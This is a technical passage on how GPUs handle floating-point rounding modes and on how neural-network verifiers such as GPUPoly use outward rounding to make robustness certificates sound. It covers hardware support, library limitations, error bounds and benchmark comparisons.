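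AMD's data-centre GPUs store the rounding direction in a register, as CPUs do. The *CDNA4 Instruction Set Architecture*, the manual for AMD's MI350 series, describes a writable mode register with one rounding field for single precision and another for both double and half precision. Each field selects one of the four IEEE directions. The sign-flipping method would suit this design well, since a program could select upward rounding once at the start.

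But AMD's software makes the register hard to use. HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, uses the same function names as NVIDIA, but supports only rounding to nearest by default, according to AMD's *HIP math API*. The `_rd`, `_ru` and `_rz` functions exist only if the program defines the macro `OCML_BASIC_ROUNDED_OPERATIONS`. In the compiler code submitted by Arsenault (2025), *clang/HIP*, defining the macro makes `__fadd_rd` call a routine in AMD's device library, which must therefore contain that routine. Without the macro, the compiler's header file defines only `__fadd_rn`, as a plain `x + y`. CUDA code that relies on directed rounding then fails to compile, which is better than silently rounding to nearest.

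A programmer could write to the mode register directly, but would then have to stop the compiler from moving arithmetic across the change. The compiler can also insert changes to the register, but only to the double-precision setting, according to a comment in the LLVM source code.

The portable alternative is to round to nearest and then step to the neighbouring number with `nextafter`, which HIP provides in both precisions. This is valid for a single operation, but it takes extra instructions and gives a looser bound. The result is between 0.5 and 1.5 ulps below the exact value, compared with less than 1 ulp for directed rounding. The step also widens results that were exact, such as a coefficient plus zero.

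### Operations with a directed version

The table compares NVIDIA's instructions with those of AMD's CDNA4 chips.

| Operation | NVIDIA | AMD CDNA4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single and double precision | All four directions, set in each instruction | All four, set in the mode register; HIP functions need the macro |
| Half precision | Nearest only | All four, in a field shared with double |
| bfloat16 | Nearest only | No rounding field of its own |
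| Packed single precision | All four for multiply-add | No separate rounding field |
| Matrix units, double | All four | Nearest only |
| Matrix units, single | No such instruction | Nearest only |
| Matrix units, half and bfloat16 | No choice; rounding unspecified | Nearest only |
| Matrix units, TF32 | No choice; rounding unspecified | Not listed |
| Matrix units, 8 bits and below | No choice | Nearest only |

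JuliaGPU's *Exposing new GPU intrinsics* lists addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and multiply-add for NVIDIA's single and double precision, each in four variants, one per rounding direction. Recent chips also have packed instructions, which do two single-precision operations at once. Docs.rs' *ptx-90-parser 0.4.3*, which reproduces NVIDIA's instruction syntax, shows a packed multiply-add that accepts any of the four directions. An interval program can therefore use packed instructions too, although both operations in an instruction must round in the same direction.

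NVIDIA's chips have no directed arithmetic for half precision or for bfloat16, which has the range of single precision but only 8 significant bits. For half precision this hardly matters, because a program can store weights in half precision to save memory and do the directed arithmetic in single precision. The product of two half-precision numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so single precision holds it exactly.

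Smooth activation functions are harder to bound because neither NVIDIA nor AMD supplies directed-rounding versions of functions such as the exponential or tanh. NVIDIA publishes error limits, such as 2 ulps for double-precision sine, and a verifier can widen its bounds by that much. AMD publishes similar figures, such as 2 ulps for single-precision tanh between −5 and 5. These are the largest errors found in tests over the stated range, so they are useful estimates but not proved limits.

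NVIDIA's matrix units support directed rounding only in double precision. *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, PTX, lists an optional rounding modifier for the double-precision form of the instruction `wmma.mma`, which multiplies an 8×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix and adds the result to an 8×8 matrix. A pull request by orkolorko to CUDA.jl, the Julia language's library for NVIDIA GPUs, makes the modifier available to Julia programs and rejects directed rounding for every other matrix format.

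If every rounding inside the instruction goes down, the result can't exceed the exact sum, whatever the order of the additions. This looks ideal for interval products, but there is a catch. With exact weights, an ordinary program picks the right end of each coefficient by the weight's sign and needs two multiply-adds per weight. A matrix instruction can't choose for each weight, so the program must separate the positive weights W⁺ from the negative weights W⁻ and compute four products:

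lower = down(A_low·W⁺ + A_high·W⁻)

upper = up(A_high·W⁺ + A_low·W⁻)

That doubles the work, which cancels the matrix units' advantage on the A100 and H100, where their peak double-precision rate is twice that of the ordinary units.

### How matrix units round in low precision

For half-precision, bfloat16 and TF32 inputs, NVIDIA's matrix units add products with at least single precision when the result is in single precision. NVIDIA explicitly leaves the order of the additions, their rounding and the treatment of subnormal inputs unspecified. People have learned about these details through experiments.

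Fasi and colleagues, in *Numerical Behavior of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2021), fed specially chosen numbers to three generations of tensor cores and found that they compute products exactly but truncate when adding them. The V100 adds four products and a running total in one step. It shifts all five numbers to match the exponent of the largest, drops the bits that no longer fit, and adds what remains.

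Suppose the running total is 1 and each of the four products is −2^-24. The exact sum is 1 − 2^-22, which single precision can represent. The V100 drops all four products and returns 1, which is too high to be a valid lower bound. Truncation can't replace rounding down because it rounds toward zero, which raises negative numbers. Stepping down to the next single-precision number doesn't fix the bound either, since that number, 1 − 2^-24, is still above the exact sum. Later chips keep slightly more bits, so the products must be smaller to cause the same failure.

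The usual error model, which assumes that each addition is off by at most half an ulp of its own result, also does not hold in the matrix unit. There, the error depends on the largest of the numbers being added, even if that number later cancels, and each dropped part can approach a whole unit in the last retained place. Error margins for these units must be derived separately for each generation of hardware.

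*MMA-Sim* (2025), a simulator of about 2,800 lines of Python, provides a basis for such derivations. It reproduces every floating-point matrix instruction on ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD (CDNA4 isn't included). Its developers inferred the order, precision and rounding of each instruction from tests, then refined their description until it matched the hardware bit for bit. They needed nine algorithms to cover the ten architectures, so a margin derived for one chip may not be valid on another.

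AMD specifies that CDNA4's matrix instructions ignore the mode register and always round to nearest. This rules out outward rounding, but an error analysis can start from a documented rounding rule, which NVIDIA's low-precision units lack.

### Why the libraries offer no choice

On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch relies on NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix products and its cuDNN library for convolutions and other neural-network layers. On a CPU, a caller can set the rounding direction and then call an ordinary matrix library, whose arithmetic follows the setting. This doesn't work on an NVIDIA GPU, because the rounding direction is fixed in each compiled instruction and the library functions have no argument for choosing another. Calling `fesetround` before a PyTorch operation on the GPU changes the rounding direction only on the CPU.

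The user doesn't control the order of the additions either. NVIDIA describes three ways to compute a dot product of four terms: one after another with separate multiplications and additions, one after another with fused multiply-adds, or in two halves that are added at the end. All three comply with IEEE 754 but can give different results. A library picks among many such programs according to the matrix sizes and the GPU. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a paper on testing GPU programs, counts the order of the sum, its division into blocks and the use of fused operations among the choices that can vary between correct programs.

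When many threads use atomic additions to add their partial results to one memory location, the hardware processes the additions in the order they arrive, which can change even between two runs of the same program. NVIDIA's atomic floating-point additions also round to nearest, with no directed version. An interval program therefore has to store the partial results separately and combine them with directed additions.

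### Why one step after a matrix product is not enough

Moving a lower bound down with `torch.nextafter` is enough to cover the rounding error of a single addition, but not that of a product computed with cuBLAS, which sums many terms. The step covers only the last rounding, not the errors of the earlier additions. When large terms cancel, those errors can exceed the result.

The problem appears even in a sum of four terms. The exact sum of −2^24, −1, −1 and 2^24 is −2, but in single precision the result depends on the order of addition and the rounding mode.

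| Order | Rounded to nearest | Then one step down | Rounded down at every addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0 | about −10^-45 | −4 |
| In two pairs | −1 | about −1.0000001 | −3 |

In both orders, the result rounded to nearest is above −2, and one step down barely changes it. Directed rounding gives −4 or −3, both valid lower bounds. The order still affects how tight the bound is, but it can no longer make the bound wrong. (This concerns the exact sum; as Szász and colleagues showed, a network that adds in another order can still produce a value outside the interval.)

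The step can fail even without cancellation, because a sum of 1,000 positive products can be off by hundreds of ulps in the worst case.

To make the library's result valid, the verifier has to subtract a margin that covers the whole sum. The previous section gave an approximate limit on this error, and Shi states it exactly:

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ·Σᵢ|xᵢ·yᵢ|, where γₙ = n·u/(1 − n·u)

It holds for any order of addition, provided n·u is below 1 and nothing overflows or underflows. In the example, with n = 4, the margin is about 8, which is wide compared with the error of 1 or 2 but makes the bound valid.

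The limit assumes that the library forms these products and adds them with ordinary rounding. A call that uses TF32 rounds the inputs first, and a matrix unit that truncates needs a larger constant. cuDNN's Winograd and Fourier convolution methods transform the image and the filter, multiply the transformed values and transform the result back, instead of forming the original products. Their rounding errors depend on intermediate numbers that don't appear in the sum Σᵢ|xᵢ·yᵢ|. A verifier that adds margins must therefore control which method the library uses, or express convolutions as matrix products.

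A smaller margin is possible if rounding errors behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. The factor n·u then shrinks to about λ·√n·u, where a larger λ makes failure less likely. For 1,000 products and λ = 8, the factor falls from 1,000u to about 250u, and the chance of exceeding it is below one in ten billion under this assumption. Such a margin is suitable for testing but doesn't give a proof, because rounding on a fixed input isn't random. Shi notes that the assumption fails for structured data such as tensors of identical values, whose errors repeat.

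In Shi's experiments, PyTorch's default tolerances, which allow a fixed relative and absolute difference, flagged 24% of correct runs of one library's GPU programs. Shi's tool, which computes a tolerance for each output from the actual inputs, raised no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. This is good evidence that careful error models can describe real hardware, but it isn't proof, because the tool relies on assumptions about the hardware's accumulators that tests can check but not prove.

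### What directed rounding costs

On NVIDIA's GPUs, a directed addition or multiply-add should take no longer than an ordinary one. Each instruction specifies its own rounding direction, so the GPU doesn't have to switch rounding modes, and the arithmetic differs only in how it rounds the final digit. Directed division takes more work, but bound propagation needs few divisions. With the repaired ReLU line from the previous section, the slope u/(u − l) can be computed with a fast, inaccurate division, because the intercept compensates for the error.

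With exact weights, the main overhead is computing and storing a second endpoint for each interval, which doubles the arithmetic and memory use. The program also loses cuBLAS's tuning, and if the replacement code is less well optimized, this can slow the program as much as the extra arithmetic does.

Directed rounding means giving up the matrix units, which on an H100 peak at about 495 trillion operations per second (teraflops) for TF32, against 67 for ordinary single-precision arithmetic. But α,β-CROWN already turns TF32 off because it is too inaccurate, so its single-precision products don't benefit from the matrix units anyway.

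The loss is greater on AMD's chips, which have matrix instructions for full single precision. AMD's cycle counts for CDNA4 imply that a matrix unit does 16 multiply-adds per cycle in double precision, 32 in single and 512 in half, none of which can round outward.

### Double precision on data-centre and consumer GPUs

Higher precision is the simplest way to shrink rounding errors, and how much it slows computation depends almost entirely on the GPU. The table gives the manufacturers' approximate peak rates in teraflops.

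| GPU | Single | Double | Single ÷ double | Double on matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.5 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 67 | 34 | 2 | 67 |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 80 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 80 | 1.3 | about 64 | 1.3 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 130 | 33 | 4 | 200, emulated |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 157 | 79 | 2 | 79 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (2022) | 83 | 1.3 | 64 | none |
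| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (2025) | 105 | 1.6 | 64 | none |

For years, data-centre cards typically ran double precision at half their single-precision speed, and consumer cards at a small fraction of theirs. The B300 is a data-centre card, but its double-precision speed is roughly that of the RTX 4090, a consumer card, because NVIDIA gave the chip area to low-precision arithmetic for AI. The advice to use a data-centre card for α,β-CROWN's `double_fp` option is therefore no longer sufficient, and a user has to check the particular model.

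Which technique is faster depends on these ratios. The next table compares arithmetic time on the ordinary units for products with exact weights, as a multiple of the time for single precision rounded to nearest.

| Arithmetic | Memory per coefficient | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, to nearest | 4 bytes | 1 | 1 |
| Single, outward | 8 bytes | 2 | 2 |
| Double, to nearest | 8 bytes | 2 | 64 |
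| Double, outward | 16 bytes | 4 | 128 |

At peak arithmetic rates, outward rounding in single precision takes about as long as ordinary rounding in double precision on an H100. Outward rounding guarantees a valid bound, while ordinary double precision gives a more accurate one without that guarantee. On an RTX 5090, outward rounding in single precision is 32 times faster than ordinary double precision. Real programs also spend time moving data, so the differences are usually smaller in practice. The measurements of GPUPoly address whether single-precision intervals stay narrow enough to certify anything.

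### Double precision from low-precision matrix units

NVIDIA emulates double-precision arithmetic on the integer matrix units as an alternative to adding more double-precision hardware, and cuBLAS has offered this emulation since late 2025. The method, known as the Ozaki scheme, splits every number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces exactly and adds the results.

For example, hardware that multiplies only two-digit decimal numbers can be used to compute 1234·5678 by splitting the factors into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1904 and 2652. Shifting each to its place and adding gives the exact product, 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. Dropping the smallest-place product, 34·78, saves a quarter of the multiplications and causes an error of at most 99·99 = 9,801 for any four-digit factors.

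In the GPU version, each piece has about 7 bits, so a double-precision significand needs eight pieces. Multiplying all pairs of pieces takes 64 integer matrix products, or 36 without the least significant ones. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. Dividing by 36 gives about 55 trillion emulated double-precision operations per second, fewer than the 67 trillion its matrix units do directly. A B200 would reach about 125 trillion, three times its native rate, and an RTX 5090 about 23 trillion, some 14 times its native rate. Emulation is therefore most attractive on chips with little double-precision hardware, though these estimates leave out the time for splitting and recombining the numbers.

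The integer products are useful for bound propagation because they are exact and can be added in any order without changing the result. All the error comes from the dropped pieces and the final floating-point additions. A specially written routine could bound the error from the dropped pieces and round the final additions outward. cuBLAS does neither, so its emulated result, like its ordinary one, is only an estimate.

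The standard error limit doesn't automatically apply to emulation either. The scheme scales each row and column by its largest entry before splitting the entries into pieces, so small entries next to a very large one can lose digits. cuBLAS can use more pieces when the data require it, which protects accuracy in practice. But a verifier that subtracts γₙ·Σᵢ|xᵢ·yᵢ| would still need a proof that the emulated product stays within that limit, or would have to turn emulation off.

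### General-purpose interval code

NVIDIA's CUDA samples include a small interval library built on the directed-rounding functions, so programmers don't have to build interval arithmetic from individual instructions. An accompanying program uses an interval version of Newton's method to find the roots of an equation.

Such a library has to handle any pair of intervals. A general interval product takes eight multiplications, three minimum operations and three maximum operations, and adding it to the running total takes two additions. That makes 16 operations, compared with two for back-substitution with exact weights.

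An H100 can issue at most about 33 trillion single-precision multiply-adds per second. An interval multiply-add with exact weights takes two of these instructions, so the GPU can perform almost 17 trillion per second. The general method allows about 2 trillion, even if every instruction runs at full speed. A verifier that used a general interval type for its matrix products would waste most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. The general type is better suited to the ReLU lines and other steps that handle each neuron once, and a purpose-built program such as GPUPoly's is better for the matrix products.

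## GPUPoly: outward rounding in every multiply-add

GPUPoly rounds outward in the matrix products of back-substitution, which are the most compute-intensive part of bound propagation. Müller and colleagues wrote it in C++ and CUDA as a GPU version of DeepPoly. It handles fully connected, convolutional, and residual networks. ERAN includes GPUPoly, whose source code is part of ELINA, the library of numerical routines that ERAN uses.

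GPUPoly bounds ReLU with the same lines as DeepPoly and also back-substitutes from every hidden layer. To make this fast and keep the bounds valid, Müller and colleagues replaced the coefficients with intervals and wrote their own matrix multiplication code.

### Linear bounds with interval coefficients

An ordinary linear bound has one number for each coefficient. GPUPoly instead stores the two endpoints of an interval for each coefficient, so each bound represents a family of planes, one for every choice of coefficients from the intervals. This family includes the plane that exact arithmetic would have produced.

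With a single input x, the planes are lines. Suppose the exact lower bound is x/3 − 1/64 and the program holds

[0.33, 0.34]·x + [−0.02, −0.01]

For x between −1 and 2, the lowest value of any line in the family is 0.34·(−1) − 0.02 = −0.36. The exact line's minimum is about −0.349, so −0.36 is a valid lower bound. The lowest line has slope 0.34 for negative x and 0.33 for positive x. Because no single line is lowest everywhere, the program has to keep both endpoints of each coefficient's interval until it has determined the sign of what the coefficient multiplies.

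To pass a bound back through an affine layer, GPUPoly computes new coefficients from the old ones:

new[h, j] = Σᵢ old[h, i]·W[i, j]

Here h is the neuron being bounded, i runs over the neurons of the layer that the bound crosses, and j is a neuron in the layer before it. The old and new coefficients are intervals, while the weights W are ordinary numbers because the network file stores them exactly. Nearly all of GPUPoly's arithmetic therefore consists of multiplying an interval by a number and adding the result to another interval.

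cuBLAS has no such operation. Müller and colleagues wrote their own and used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source template library for matrix products, to organise the work around it. CUTLASS divides the matrices into tiles that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. A group of threads loads a tile of coefficients and a tile of weights, and uses each number many times before it fetches the next tiles. A programmer can substitute another number type and multiply-add and still keep this tiling, so GPUPoly loses less of a standard library's efficiency than a matrix product written from scratch might.

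Storing the coefficients as intervals doubles the memory they need, but doesn't increase the memory for the weights. Bounding 32,768 neurons in terms of 32,768 others takes about 1.07 billion coefficients. As double-precision intervals, they occupy 17 GB, more than the 16 GB on the V100 that Müller and colleagues used. When a matrix doesn't fit, GPUPoly processes its rows in chunks, so using intervals may require more chunks but doesn't necessarily make the computation fail.

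### The multiply-add, step by step

Murray reproduces the multiply-add from the ELINA source. For a coefficient [a_low, a_high], a weight w and a running total [c_low, c_high], it computes

p₁ = nearest(a_low·w)

p₂ = nearest(a_high·w)

lower = down( below(min(p₁, p₂)) + c_low )

upper = up( above(max(p₁, p₂)) + c_high )

The functions "below" and "above" stand for a `nextafter` step down or up. The additions use the directed-rounding functions from the previous section, such as `__dadd_rd`.

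The table works through an example in three-digit decimal arithmetic, with the coefficient [1.24, 1.26], the weight −0.813 and the total [2.02, 2.04].

| Step | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum of the rounded products | −1.02 | −1.01 |
| One step outward | −1.03 | −1.00 |
| Directed addition to the total | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Exact result, for comparison | 0.99562 | 1.03188 |

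The step outward is necessary here because rounding to nearest raised the lower product from its exact value of −1.02438 to −1.02. Without the step, adding this to 2.02 would give 1.00, which is above the exact lower end.

Taking the minimum or maximum after rounding is safe because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The smaller rounded product is therefore the rounded value of the smaller exact product. Using the minimum and maximum also means the program doesn't have to test the sign of the weight.

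When a result is rounded to nearest, one floating-point step outward is enough to reach or pass the exact value. This holds even at a power of two, where the gap to the next number below is only half the gap to the next number above. The repaired ReLU line relied on this fact too.

**Directed addition.** Both numbers in the lower sum are now at or below their exact counterparts, so the sum, rounded down, is also at or below the exact sum. The same reasoning applies to the upper sum, which is rounded up. This holds as each term is added, so the final interval contains the exact sum.

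Very small products need no special treatment. In single precision, a product of 10^-50 rounds to 0, and one step down or up from 0 gives about −1.4·10^-45 or +1.4·10^-45, the subnormal numbers closest to zero. The exact product lies between them. A margin proportional to the result would fail here because it would also be 0. The step works only if the GPU keeps subnormal numbers, so it isn't safe in the compiler's fast mode.

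The bounds also stay valid on overflow. If a positive product is too large for the format, it becomes infinity. One step down from infinity is the largest finite number, which is below the exact product, and the upper bound stays infinite. However, the resulting interval is useless for certifying anything.

The step widens the interval even when a product is exactly zero. The program still moves the product to −1.4·10^-45 for the lower end. Adding that to a total of 1 and rounding down gives 1 − 2^-24, the next number below 1. Every zero term moves each end of the total by one ulp, although the exact sum hasn't changed. Zeros are common in back-substitution, because a ReLU whose input is never positive removes its neuron from the bound. If a dense product has 500 terms and half of them are zero, those terms alone move each end by 250 ulps.

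### Counting the operations

The source has separate versions of the multiply-add for different kinds of factors. In each, the running total is an interval.

| Factors | Multiplications | Minima and maxima | Steps outward | Directed additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number × number | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Interval × number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Interval × interval | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

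Products with the weight matrices use the multiply-add for an interval and a number. Concretization uses the one for two intervals, since both the coefficient and the input coordinate are intervals. It needs only one such operation per coefficient, so it takes little time compared with the matrix products.

GPUPoly multiplies two intervals with four multiplications instead of the usual eight. It computes both ends of the result from the same four products, rounded to nearest, then moves each end outward to cover the rounding error.

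An ordinary program does a multiply-add in two operations, or one if it uses the fused instruction. By this count, GPUPoly does four to eight times as many, which is consistent with Müller and colleagues' statement that soundness "more than doubles" the number of operations. The true factor is probably higher, because CUDA builds `nextafter` from several simpler instructions.

Two directed fused multiply-adds would also enclose the exact result:

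lower = down(a_low·w + c_low) and upper = up(a_high·w + c_high), if w ≥ 0

lower = down(a_high·w + c_low) and upper = up(a_low·w + c_high), if w < 0

Apart from checking the sign of w, this takes two instructions instead of eight or more. It also gives a tighter interval because it rounds only once. In the three-digit example, the lower end would be 0.995 instead of 0.99. A zero product would leave the total unchanged.

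GPUPoly's multiply-add therefore takes more computation and gives looser bounds than necessary for a guarantee about the real-number network alone. Müller and colleagues chose it because they wanted their certificates to hold for the network's floating-point execution as well.

### The strong build and its certification levels

Directed rounding and intervals account for the verifier's own rounding errors. GPUPoly also accounts for rounding errors during inference, when the network itself runs, by moving each term of a sum to the next representable number. Müller and colleagues explain in a poster that GPUPoly does this because a network may add its terms in a different order.

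The compile-time option `STRONG_FP_SOUNDNESS` selects the multiply-add described above. According to a comment in the source, the intended guarantee covers the case where the "user evaluates with precision T, in any order for additions", where T is the number format GPUPoly computes in. The strong build is the default, and ERAN ships it. Building without the option gives a weaker version without this guarantee. GPUPoly prints S (strong) or W (weak) after its version number to show which build is running.

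GPUPoly can compute in double or single precision, with a certification level for each. Level 3 uses double precision, and its certificates hold for a network that runs in double precision with any rounding mode and any order of addition. Level 4 is the same except that both the analysis and the network use single precision.

The formats have to match because a more precise verifier can miss rounding errors in a less precise network, such as the loss of the 1 in computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (2004) states the general rule for interval analysis of programs, which is that the analysis may use a less precise format than the program, but not a more precise one.

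GPUPoly sets its precision according to the format of the input box, and ERAN always supplies the box in double precision. As Murray points out, anyone who runs GPUPoly through ERAN therefore gets level 3. The certificate covers the real-number network and, by the developers' account, its double-precision execution. It does not cover execution in single precision or lower, which is how most networks run. Murray had to modify ERAN to obtain level 4.

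Precision also affects speed. ERAN defaults to double precision, which is slow on consumer cards and leaves most of their arithmetic capacity unused.

### From Miné's widening to a single step

Müller and colleagues refer to Miné for the details of how they account for rounding during inference. Miné developed the method for an analyser that checks avionics software for errors such as overflow and division by zero. The method replaces each floating-point operation with a linear expression over the real numbers, whose interval coefficients are wide enough to include every possible rounding.

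For a single-precision addition, Miné's rule adds the linear expressions for the two operands. It then widens the result by 2^-23 times the size of every coefficient in both operands, and by the smallest positive number in the format. The factor 2^-23 is twice the unit roundoff, which is enough for any rounding mode, and the smallest positive number covers underflow.

GPUPoly's code is simpler than Miné's rule in two ways. It moves a product by one ulp, while Miné's relative term is between one and two ulps. For a coefficient of 1.99, that term is 2^-23·1.99, or almost two ulps. GPUPoly also moves only the new product in each addition and relies on directed rounding for the running total, while Miné widens both operands.

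Neither simplification affects the guarantee for the real-number network, which follows from the step-by-step argument above. The guarantee for the network's execution needs a further argument, and Murray gives a partial one for why GPUPoly can leave the additions unwidened. If the verifier's lower total and lower product are at or below the network's total and product, the verifier's new total is also at or below the network's new total, whichever way the network rounds. This is because rounding preserves order and rounding down never gives a larger result than any other mode.

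That argument requires the verifier and the network to add corresponding terms in the same order. They do so when GPUPoly propagates intervals forward through the network, but in back-substitution they compute different sums. A neuron adds up contributions from the neurons before it, whereas new[h, j] adds up the paths from neuron j through all the neurons after it. Directed rounding in the second sum does not automatically cover rounding in the first. Murray assumes that the promise about other summation orders holds, and a later section describes networks that test it.

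### How the intervals widen across layers

Back-substitution makes the intervals wider at every layer, even without the extra step. If each old coefficient has an interval of width rᵢ, the new one has a width of at least

Σᵢ rᵢ·|W[i, j]|

The coefficients themselves are sums of positive and negative terms, which partly cancel. Their widths are sums of absolute values, which can't cancel.

The difference can become large. Suppose every layer has 500 neurons, with weights of about 0.05 and random signs, and no ReLU removes any terms. A coefficient then stays about the same size from one layer to the next, because a sum of 500 randomly signed terms is only about √500·0.05 ≈ 1.1 times a typical old coefficient. But the width grows by a factor of 500·0.05 = 25 per layer.

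In single precision, the first matrix product leaves a width of about 10^-6. Four more layers multiply it by 25^4, or about 390,000, to about 0.4. The coefficients are still around 0.05, so nearly all their intervals contain zero. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, the verifier can't choose between the lower and upper lines, and back-substitution loses the cancellation that makes it tight. In double precision, the width is 2^29 times smaller, about 7·10^-10, and has no practical effect.

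Real networks differ from this one in the size of their weights and in how many neurons each ReLU removes. But the example suggests that in deep, wide networks, rounding widens single-precision intervals much more than the error of one operation would lead us to expect. Murray's 2026 measurements, covered in the next section, support this.

### How sparsity and early termination offset the cost

Two features of GPUPoly save far more work on some networks than outward rounding adds. One is its treatment of convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on only a small block of the layer before. Müller and colleagues call this block the neuron's dependence set. If a block is W neurons wide, the corresponding block one layer further back has width

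(W − 1)·s + f

where f is the width of the filter and s is its stride, the distance it moves between neighbouring outputs. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, a single neuron depends on a 3×3 block, then on a 5×5 block, and so on.

In layers of 32×32 positions with 32 channels, or 32,768 neurons each, a bound on one neuron has 3·3·32 = 288 nonzero coefficients after the first step and 5·5·32 = 800 after the second. GPUPoly stores only these, in small dense matrices, which reduces the memory by factors of about 114 and 41, while using intervals doubles it. Leaving out the zeros also tightens the bounds, because this multiply-add would widen the total by an ulp at each end for every zero term. Fully connected layers have no such blocks of nonzero coefficients, so GPUPoly gains neither benefit there.

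The other feature is early termination. GPUPoly first propagates plain intervals forward through the network, which is fast but gives loose bounds. If these bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative or never positive, the ReLU is exactly linear over that range, and tighter bounds would not improve its relaxation. GPUPoly removes that neuron's row from the matrix and back-substitutes only the remaining rows. During back-substitution, it regularly recomputes the bounds and removes the rows of any other neurons whose input sign is now fixed. Because GPUPoly rounds the intervals outward, rounding errors can't make it misjudge a sign, so removing a row can't make the result wrong.

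How much this saves depends mainly on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet18, a residual network with 558,000 neurons, on CIFAR-10 images, using the same rounding in every operation for both. For the version trained against simulated attacks, the median time was 397 seconds per image. For the version trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to certify, it was 16.9 milliseconds, about 23,000 times shorter, even though the permitted change to the image was over 15 times larger.

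### The 2021 results

The best-known figure for GPUPoly is a median runtime of 34.5 milliseconds per image on a V100 for ResNet34, a network with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons. GPUPoly certified 229 of the 356 correctly classified images at a radius of 8/255. The result shows that a verifier can use outward rounding and still verify a large network quickly. But this network was also trained with DiffAI, so early termination removed most of the work. The median does not reflect the runs in which early termination fails, which can take orders of magnitude longer.

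On smaller networks, Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which runs on the GPU with ordinary rounding. The table lists three of their MNIST networks.

| Network | Training | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by GPUPoly | Median time, CROWN-IBP | Median time, GPUPoly | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig | DiffAI | 5,312 | 8,809 | 220 µs | 537 µs | 2.4 |
| 6×500 | Ordinary | 0 | 7,291 | 130 µs | 9.06 ms | 70 |
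| ConvSuper | Ordinary | 0 | 8,885 | 300 µs | 266 ms | 890 |

The ratio of 70 for the 6×500 network does not measure the overhead of outward rounding, because CROWN-IBP back-substitutes only from the outputs, while GPUPoly can do so from every hidden neuron. The network has 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and ten outputs. Back-substituting lower and upper bounds for all the hidden layers takes about 4.5 billion multiply-adds without early termination, whereas CROWN-IBP needs only about 20 million, including its interval pass.

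GPUPoly's method can thus involve over 200 times as many multiply-adds, even before counting the extra work of rounding, which is more than enough to explain a ratio of 70. The results for the other two networks also suggest that rounding isn't the main cause. The ratio ranges from 2.4 to 890, although the time for one outward-rounded multiply-add doesn't depend on how a network was trained.

GPUPoly's extra computation also lets it certify images. CROWN-IBP is much faster on the 6×500 network, but its bounds are too loose to certify any of the 9,844 images.

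Müller and colleagues also compared GPUPoly with DeepPoly, which ran on a 14-core CPU. On the first 500 MNIST test images and the same 6×500 network, each program certified 334 of the 493 correctly classified images. DeepPoly took 8.3 seconds per image and GPUPoly took 9.06 milliseconds. Both programs use the same relaxation and are designed to be sound in floating point, so the comparison shows the benefit of the GPU and the new algorithms. It can't be used to measure how many certificates are lost to outward rounding, because both programs round outward.

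The full version of CROWN would have been a better baseline, since it is as precise as DeepPoly and has a GPU implementation with ordinary rounding. Müller and colleagues left it out because it ran out of memory on most of their networks. Even that comparison would not have isolated the effect of rounding, because the two programs also handle sparsity and early termination differently.

The 2021 experiments therefore don't isolate how much outward rounding slows GPUPoly or how many certificates it loses. Measuring this would take two builds of GPUPoly that differ only in their arithmetic, one with interval coefficients and the other with ordinary numbers rounded to nearest. The tables also don't distinguish between single- and double-precision runs, although GPUPoly supports both and the choice affects speed and the tightness of the bounds.

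### Later verifiers that round outward

GPUPoly still appears to be the only published tool that performs back-substitution on a GPU with directed rounding throughout. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), PyRAT controls rounding only on the CPU, and users can turn this sound mode off for speed. Murray knew of no public verifier other than ERAN that is sound in floating point and has been shown to work on networks with several hundred thousand weights.

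JET (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) rounds outward on a GPU but uses neither linear relaxations nor back-substitution. It verifies a property by searching for a counterexample. Each neuron becomes a variable with an interval of possible values, and each operation becomes a constraint between variables. JET adds the negation of the property as another constraint, so a solution to the whole system is an input that violates the property.

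The solver narrows the intervals in both directions. From x = y + z, it can compute a range for x from those of y and z, and a range for y from those of x and z. It keeps the overlap of the old and new ranges. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the input box contains no counterexample, and JET discards it. Directed rounding makes this safe by preventing rounding errors from narrowing an interval too far and excluding a real counterexample.

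When narrowing isn't enough, JET tests the midpoint of the box as a possible counterexample. If the midpoint isn't one, JET cuts the widest input interval in two and repeats the process for both halves. It gives up on a box once its width falls to 10^-6, and then reports "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere. It declares a network safe only if it has ruled out every box.

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on a V100 with the nine problems they also used for PyRAT. JET found counterexamples for two of the three smallest networks and ran out of time on the other seven problems. It gave no wrong answers but didn't prove any network safe, so the experiment is stronger evidence that JET can find counterexamples than that it can certify networks.

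Other verifiers did worse on the two problems that JET solved. With its attack switched off, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported one of the two networks as safe when run on the GPU, and both when run on the CPU. Tsao and Talbot regard such results as signs of numerical instability, but they did not trace the wrong answers to particular rounding errors, so a programming error remains possible. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN ran with its attack and a different solver, and made no mistakes on problems of this kind.

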